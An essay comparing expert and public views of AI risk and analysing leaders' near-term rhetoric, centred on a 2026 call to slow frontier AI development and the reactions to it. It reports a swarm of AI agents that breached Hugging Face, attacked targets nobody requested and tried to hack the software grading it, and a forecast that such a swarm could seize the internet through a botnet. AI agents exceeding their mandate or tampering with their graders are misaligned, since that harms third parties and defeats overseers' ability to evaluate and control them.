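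The forecasts for self-driving vehicles show why it is hard to compare how unsure the two groups were. The typical expert thought there was a 50% chance that the vehicles' share of trips in 2030 would fall between 8% and 35%. For the typical member of the public, the range was 5% to 20%. The expert's range was wider, at 27 percentage points compared with 15, but each range was about 1.3 times the group's median forecast. Relative to their forecasts, the two groups were about equally unsure.

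Studies of other sciences also complicate the idea. Lahsen observed and interviewed people who build climate models, along with atmospheric scientists they work with. The builders were sometimes less able than users to identify their models' shortcomings. It was also often hard to tell builders from users, as it is in AI, where someone who trains one model may use another to write the code.

MacKenzie's trough is also about whether a technology works as its makers claim. A researcher could be certain that AI will soon outperform scientists and be frightened for that reason. The trough is therefore a useful warning against assuming that being close to a technology makes people confident in it, but it is little help in predicting who will want AI to slow down.

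### Nuclear power, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Experts and the public also disagreed about the risks of earlier technologies. In a 1987 article, *Perception of Risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic compared how different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, while experts on risk ranked it 20th. But the League's members ranked X-rays lower than the experts did, at 22nd rather than 7th.

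Slovic found that experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Other people also considered whether a hazard was new, whether they could control it, whether it might kill many people at once and whether those who bore the risk got the benefit. He thought these concerns were legitimate and that experts should not dismiss them as mistakes.

AI is new, hard for most people to avoid and largely controlled by a few companies, so Slovic's work would predict widespread unease even among people who think a disaster is unlikely. The members of the public in LEAP fit that description well. The parallel with nuclear power is imperfect because the experts in Slovic's study thought nuclear power was fairly safe, whereas LEAP's experts think AI is more likely than not to cause a major accident by 2050.

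O'Donovan and colleagues note that in surveys on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and synthetic biology (redesigning living things), the public saw higher risks and lower benefits than scientists did. Few people expected either technology to take their jobs or outwit them, so the similar gap suggests that part of the difference over AI has little to do with AI itself. Experts and the public may judge risks differently, or scientists may tend to think well of whatever they work on.

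Scientists could think well of their field because hopeful people choose to enter it, or because working in it makes them hopeful. In his interview about Pew's survey, Wiblin suggested that people who think about a subject all day can end up with "very different attitudes" from everyone else, without either side being ignorant. A survey team could test which comes first by questioning students before they choose a specialism and again some years later. If those who went into AI were already more hopeful, teaching the public more about AI would probably do little to close the gap.

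## Why leaders talk about the near term

Most people hear about AI from company heads and politicians more often than from researchers, and these leaders mostly talk about the next few months or years. Some predict enormous change very soon. Others discuss only what AI is doing now, or who is ahead this year, and leave out later effects. A leader who expects superhuman AI by 2029 is worried about the same risks that the second group ignores, though both can look like short-term thinkers.

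Company heads have made near-term predictions of both disaster and triumph. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned of an imminent "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In June 2025 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030", as Wilkins (2025) reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*. Politicians make near-term predictions too. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year.

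In September 2026, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as claims about things that won't happen, and talked instead about the US lead over China. The same week, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote mainly about the safety of products that companies were about to release. He mentioned AI that improves itself only as something companies should not race towards.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

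Trump and Zuckerberg were responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that Amodei published on 12 September (Amodei, 2026). In it, he called on companies and governments to slow the rate at which AI models become more capable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months.

One reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's system. Amodei describes a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the software grading it.

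The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast holds only if AI becomes much more capable while remaining as badly aligned as the agents in the incident. Amodei wants to slow the growth in capabilities so that researchers have time to fix the alignment problem.

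His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
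3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Amodei considered a ban on obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible international agreement. He thought it would be harder to get rival countries to test models before release, and harder still to get them to agree to a "speed limit" on self-improving AI.

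He does not want companies to stop training models. "Progress will still seem fast", he writes, and he hopes to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to make AI safe to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

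The essay's dates also help explain its urgency. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, so on his timetable the first very large danger comes years before the largest benefit. Someone who expected the benefit first would have much less reason to slow down.

### Leaders who agreed

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote the same day that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that his company would also let in outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only "Dario is right", so it is unclear how much of the plan he supports. Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

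Altman later explained that he did not mean stopping. He wrote that AI progress would still be rapid, but that "it should be slower than it otherwise could be" because monitoring and other safety measures have significant costs. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) quoted this along with an OpenAI post from a few days before Amodei's essay. In that post, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, supported international work on deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

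Hassabis favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in January, and *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) counts leaders at Google among the supporters of a coordinated slowdown. But in October he told the Wall Street Journal that it was completely wrong to regulate something people do not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation does more harm than none (reported in Chinese in 程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). His views are consistent if he wants companies to agree on a pace among themselves, but Amodei thinks some of this coordination would need government support.

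### Leaders who objected

Zuckerberg said each company should decide for itself how fast it can safely move. His main argument, reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), was that companies already have good reason to be careful because they face "significant liability" for harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months to make it safe, without first asking everyone else to do the same. He also thought companies should devote most of their computing power to serving users.

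Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, went further and said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train their models, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money.

Liability gives a company good reason to avoid harm that a court could trace to its product and that the company could afford to pay for. It is a weaker safeguard against the event Amodei describes. A company that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might go bankrupt long before compensating everyone, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed most people.

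David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). But he told them to stop pretending that they needed permission or that their motives were purely altruistic, saying they faced massive liability if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack.

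Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone. Berkowitz reports that OpenAI said in August it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But one company's restraint may do little about a danger that any of its rivals could also cause. If three companies are a year away from a dangerous model and one pauses for six months, the other two will still have one in a year.

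Other critics thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic's market position. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing to "stop open source" and concentrate enormous power in his own company. The charge is partly plausible. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones. A large company can afford such tests more easily than a new one, and the makers of open models would find it hardest to show that their products will stay safe, because anyone can download and alter them.

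Altman and Musk's support does not refute the charge, since the leading companies might all gain from rules that hold back those behind them. Anthropic's position on the rules that would hurt it most, such as a cap on the computing power of the largest companies, would be better evidence. But the essay's forecast could still be correct even if the essay was good for business.

### The argument about China

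Trump's main objection was that the United States would lose its lead. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that the warnings were exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising them. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN the same day that "China will overlap us" if there were a moratorium, and that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race. Both men were arguing against a halt, which Amodei had not proposed.

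Trump hardened his position the next day, saying that the United States needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also insisted that the country keep its lead over China. Hsiao's *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) reports that Trump said the proposed slowdown would help China, whereas Chinese state media described it as an American strategy to contain China. European governments said that halting AI was not an option, according to the same article.

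Amodei argues that slowing AI development from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares this with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

The size of the advantage depends on how long the delay is and what China does. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and both countries are advancing at the same speed. If American companies then take three months longer than planned to reach a given level of capability, and Chinese companies do not slow down, the lead shrinks to five months. If the American companies take a year longer, China gets there first. Here each month of safety work shortens the lead by a month, so the United States could take Amodei's extra "year or two" and stay ahead only if its lead were longer than that or if China slowed too.

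He and his colleagues have two replies. The third step of his plan is an agreement with China, and Heck calls for an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would slow Chinese companies without their consent. Chinese companies might also slow down somewhat on their own if they rely on copying American advances. But the chip policy may make the agreement harder to reach, since Chinese state media would call it containment.

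### What the companies have done since

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies met at the White House and signed what Anthropic calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement among six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Zuckerberg attended and spoke of the need to build public confidence in the technology, and the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

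The accord responds to the warnings without requiring a slowdown. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Audits can show whether a company is keeping its safety promises, which Amodei sees as necessary for pacing, but a company can pass an audit while moving as fast as before.

Anthropic has carried out the first step of Amodei's plan. On 15 October it announced that it had started giving a team from the nonprofit METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

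METR published its first results under this arrangement on 5 November. One of them, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company that used evaluators only for publicity would presumably have preferred a different finding.

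The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the limits of this kind of oversight. It examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down. METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the most important facts about the pace of AI largely on trust, though they can now rely on METR's word as well as Anthropic's.

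Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, and that its officials had discussed pausing tests. ABC News reported that in mid-September Anthropic was still heading towards a potentially record-breaking share offering.

It is hard to tell whether either company is now developing AI more slowly. Altman promised progress slower than it "otherwise could be", but nobody outside a company knows how fast it could have gone. If OpenAI delays a model from January to March, the public sees only the March release. Outsiders could check such a promise if the company gave evaluators its planned schedule in advance or accepted a fixed limit, such as a minimum time for safety tests.

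### Whether leaders believe their own dates

The simplest explanation for why leaders talk about the near term is that they sincerely expect very powerful AI soon. If they are right, the largest risks fall within the next few years, so discussing the near term means discussing catastrophe.

Slow lawmaking gives leaders another reason to talk about the near term. If a law takes two years to pass, people who expect a danger in two years have to start asking for the law now. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier AI could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that it now does most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

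A rival explanation is that urgent claims win attention. Some of the urgency comes from journalists. Amodei wrote that he worried about what a swarm could do in 6 to 12 months, and Axios reported that swarms could take over the internet in as little as six months. Axios left out the longer end of his range and most of the condition he attached.

Changes in leaders' forecasts over time can help separate the two explanations. Someone who wants attention can always say that AGI is five years away, so their predicted date moves one year later every year. A sincere forecaster should change the date as evidence comes in. The table shows Hassabis's forecasts as 程 reported them, counting the oldest from mid-2025.

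| When Hassabis said it | Time until AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2025 | 5–10 years | 2030–2035 |
| Early 2026 | 3–5 years | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

His predicted dates have moved earlier as AI has improved quickly, which is better evidence of sincere belief than a constant promise of "five years" would be. He also sets a high bar for AGI. In February he proposed testing whether an AI given only the scientific knowledge people had before 1901 could work out Einstein's 1905 discoveries without help. Someone who just wanted to announce AGI early would choose an easier test. But a leader competing with bolder rivals for attention might also shorten his forecasts, so the earlier dates are not conclusive. A leader publicly moving a date back after a disappointing year would be stronger evidence.

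Leaders' private behaviour is better evidence of what they believe than their public statements, because no audience rewards it. If they believe what they say, their internal plans, emails and forecasts should contain about the same dates as their speeches. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives "express fear privately" suggests that some of them play down the danger in public. The attention theory predicts the opposite, but Coxon's claim is one person's account.

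Leaders' willingness to make financial sacrifices is also evidence of their sincerity. OpenAI's postponed share sale fits sincere concern, although a delay of some months is a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. Anthropic's plans for its own share sale could count against Amodei's sincerity, or he may think that a careful company needs money to stay at the front. Both companies' choices fit more than one motive, so neither shows whether the concern is sincere.

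Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is specific enough to test. If nobody has taken over the internet by then, that won't prove him wrong, because he wrote that a swarm could do it, not that one would. Evaluators could test this more directly by releasing agents into a large, isolated copy of part of the internet and measuring how far they spread.

### Elections, money and the evidence for present harms

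Other leaders discuss only immediate effects, which sincere belief in powerful AI cannot explain. They may do so because there is better evidence of present harms. For example, legislators can hear testimony from victims of deepfakes, but not from victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

If this is the main reason, leaders should start discussing a risk when evidence for it appears, even if its worst effects are far away. The Hugging Face incident partly fits this prediction. It gave Amodei a real event to cite and, according to Berkowitz, prompted a Senate investigation. But Trump and Johnson had access to the same evidence and were unmoved, so they must have had other reasons.

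Leaders may talk about the near term partly because of elections and funding. A politician who faces voters in November gains little from preventing a disaster in 2035, and a company that is about to sell shares wants to talk about next year's products. To test this, researchers could compare what senators say about AI shortly before an election with what they say when they have five years left, or compare legislators who are retiring with those who are not. They could also compare a company's statements before and after it raises money. If leaders are only following the evidence, elections and fundraising should make little difference to what they say.

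Trump fits this explanation poorly. The US constitution bars him from a third term. He also rejected a slowdown less than two months before midterm elections, although most Americans in repeated polls said AI was moving too fast. He may have judged that few people would base their vote on the issue. But his stated reason, that "whoever wins AI, wins", only makes sense if he expects the winner to keep a large advantage for a long time.

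Competition is a better explanation for what he and Johnson say. It also applies to companies, and it can produce either habit. A leader in a close race has to think about the next few months whether he expects AI to transform the world or just to sell well. If competition is the cause, a leader should talk more about the long term once a binding agreement covers his rivals, or once they can't catch up.

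Belief in powerful AI best explains why Amodei and Hassabis talk about the near term, while rivalry with China best explains why Trump and Johnson do. Zuckerberg's reasons are less clear. He may expect slower progress than Amodei does, or he may expect the same progress and think his own company can handle it.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Many critics think leaders like Amodei talk too much about catastrophe. They argue that people can pay attention to only so many problems, so each headline about extinction draws attention away from biased software, fraud and lost jobs. Companies may even welcome this focus, because distant dangers make their products sound powerful and don't require expensive changes today. O'Donovan and colleagues made a similar point when they urged policymakers to work on risks that already concern people.

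Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this argument in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about catastrophic and immediate risks.

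People who read headlines about catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but stayed just as worried about immediate harms. This contradicts the critics' view, which implies that concern about immediate harms should have fallen. In general, people were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which worry about one risk reduces worry about another. With so many participants, a large effect of that kind would have been hard to miss. But the experiments measured how people felt just after reading headlines. Someone who hears about extinction every week for a year might respond differently.

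The experiments also cannot show what happens to resources that are limited. A Senate committee has a fixed number of days for hearings, and a regulator with ten AI specialists cannot put all of them on both hiring software and rogue agents. A better test of whether leaders are distracted would compare hearings, bills and budgets for present harms before and after a wave of warnings like the one in September 2026. These could fall, as the critics expect, or rise if alarm about catastrophe makes politicians take AI in general more seriously.

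The distinction between present and later harm hardly matters for some risks. Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks and economic disruption, both of which had already begun in some form. Companies that learn to stop AI agents from attacking the wrong targets will reduce both present and later harm.

### What officials have told researchers

Speeches are a poor guide to what politicians think, because politicians choose their words for an audience. Confidential surveys are better. For *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed local US policymakers in 2022 and 2023, before and after the boom in public interest that followed ChatGPT.

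The officials expected AI to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to help with innovation and infrastructure. Many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most supported government regulation, and a majority of Republican officials came to support it between the two rounds.

These answers predate almost everything that leaders were arguing about in 2026, and they come from town and county officials, who have no power over frontier companies. But they suggest that officials also stick to immediate effects because many do not feel qualified to discuss anything else. County officials who are unsure what a chatbot can do today are unlikely to want to make claims about superintelligence.

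A similar survey of members of Congress would be much more useful now, especially if it included their forecasts of when AI will outperform people at most work. If legislators who expect this within five years support a slowdown and the rest oppose it, they disagree mainly about forecasts. If both groups oppose it equally, their forecasts influence their positions less than concerns about China or the next election.

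### How leaders' horizons compare with everyone else's

Leaders who predict AGI within two or three years expect it much sooner than most researchers do in their published forecasts. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, nearly 20 years later than Hassabis's latest dates for AGI. That forecast is old and the definitions differ, but even in spring 2026 the experts on the LEAP panel gave only a 23% chance to the "rapid" progress by 2030 that Hassabis and Amodei treat as likely. The leaders may know more because they have seen unreleased models, or they may be too confident in their own companies.

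The public generally expects slower progress than experts do, so predictions of AGI by 2029 probably sound even stranger to most voters. Voters worry about issues such as jobs, fake news and privacy, which are closer to the topics of leaders who discuss only immediate effects. But those leaders, such as Trump and Johnson, tend to put the race with China first, whereas in AP-NORC's September poll far more people gave high priority to keeping AI under human control than to competing with China. On that question the public is closer to Amodei, though most people probably don't share his timetable.

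Hassabis thinks the public is not at all prepared for what AGI will do to society and the economy, and that the best way to win people over is to cure major diseases. The UCL survey gives him some support, since researchers and the public differed most over AI's benefits. But a new drug would not address fears of losing a job or losing control of AI. The best-informed people in Bryson Gillette's survey were keen on cures, but they were also the most likely to want superhuman AI held back.
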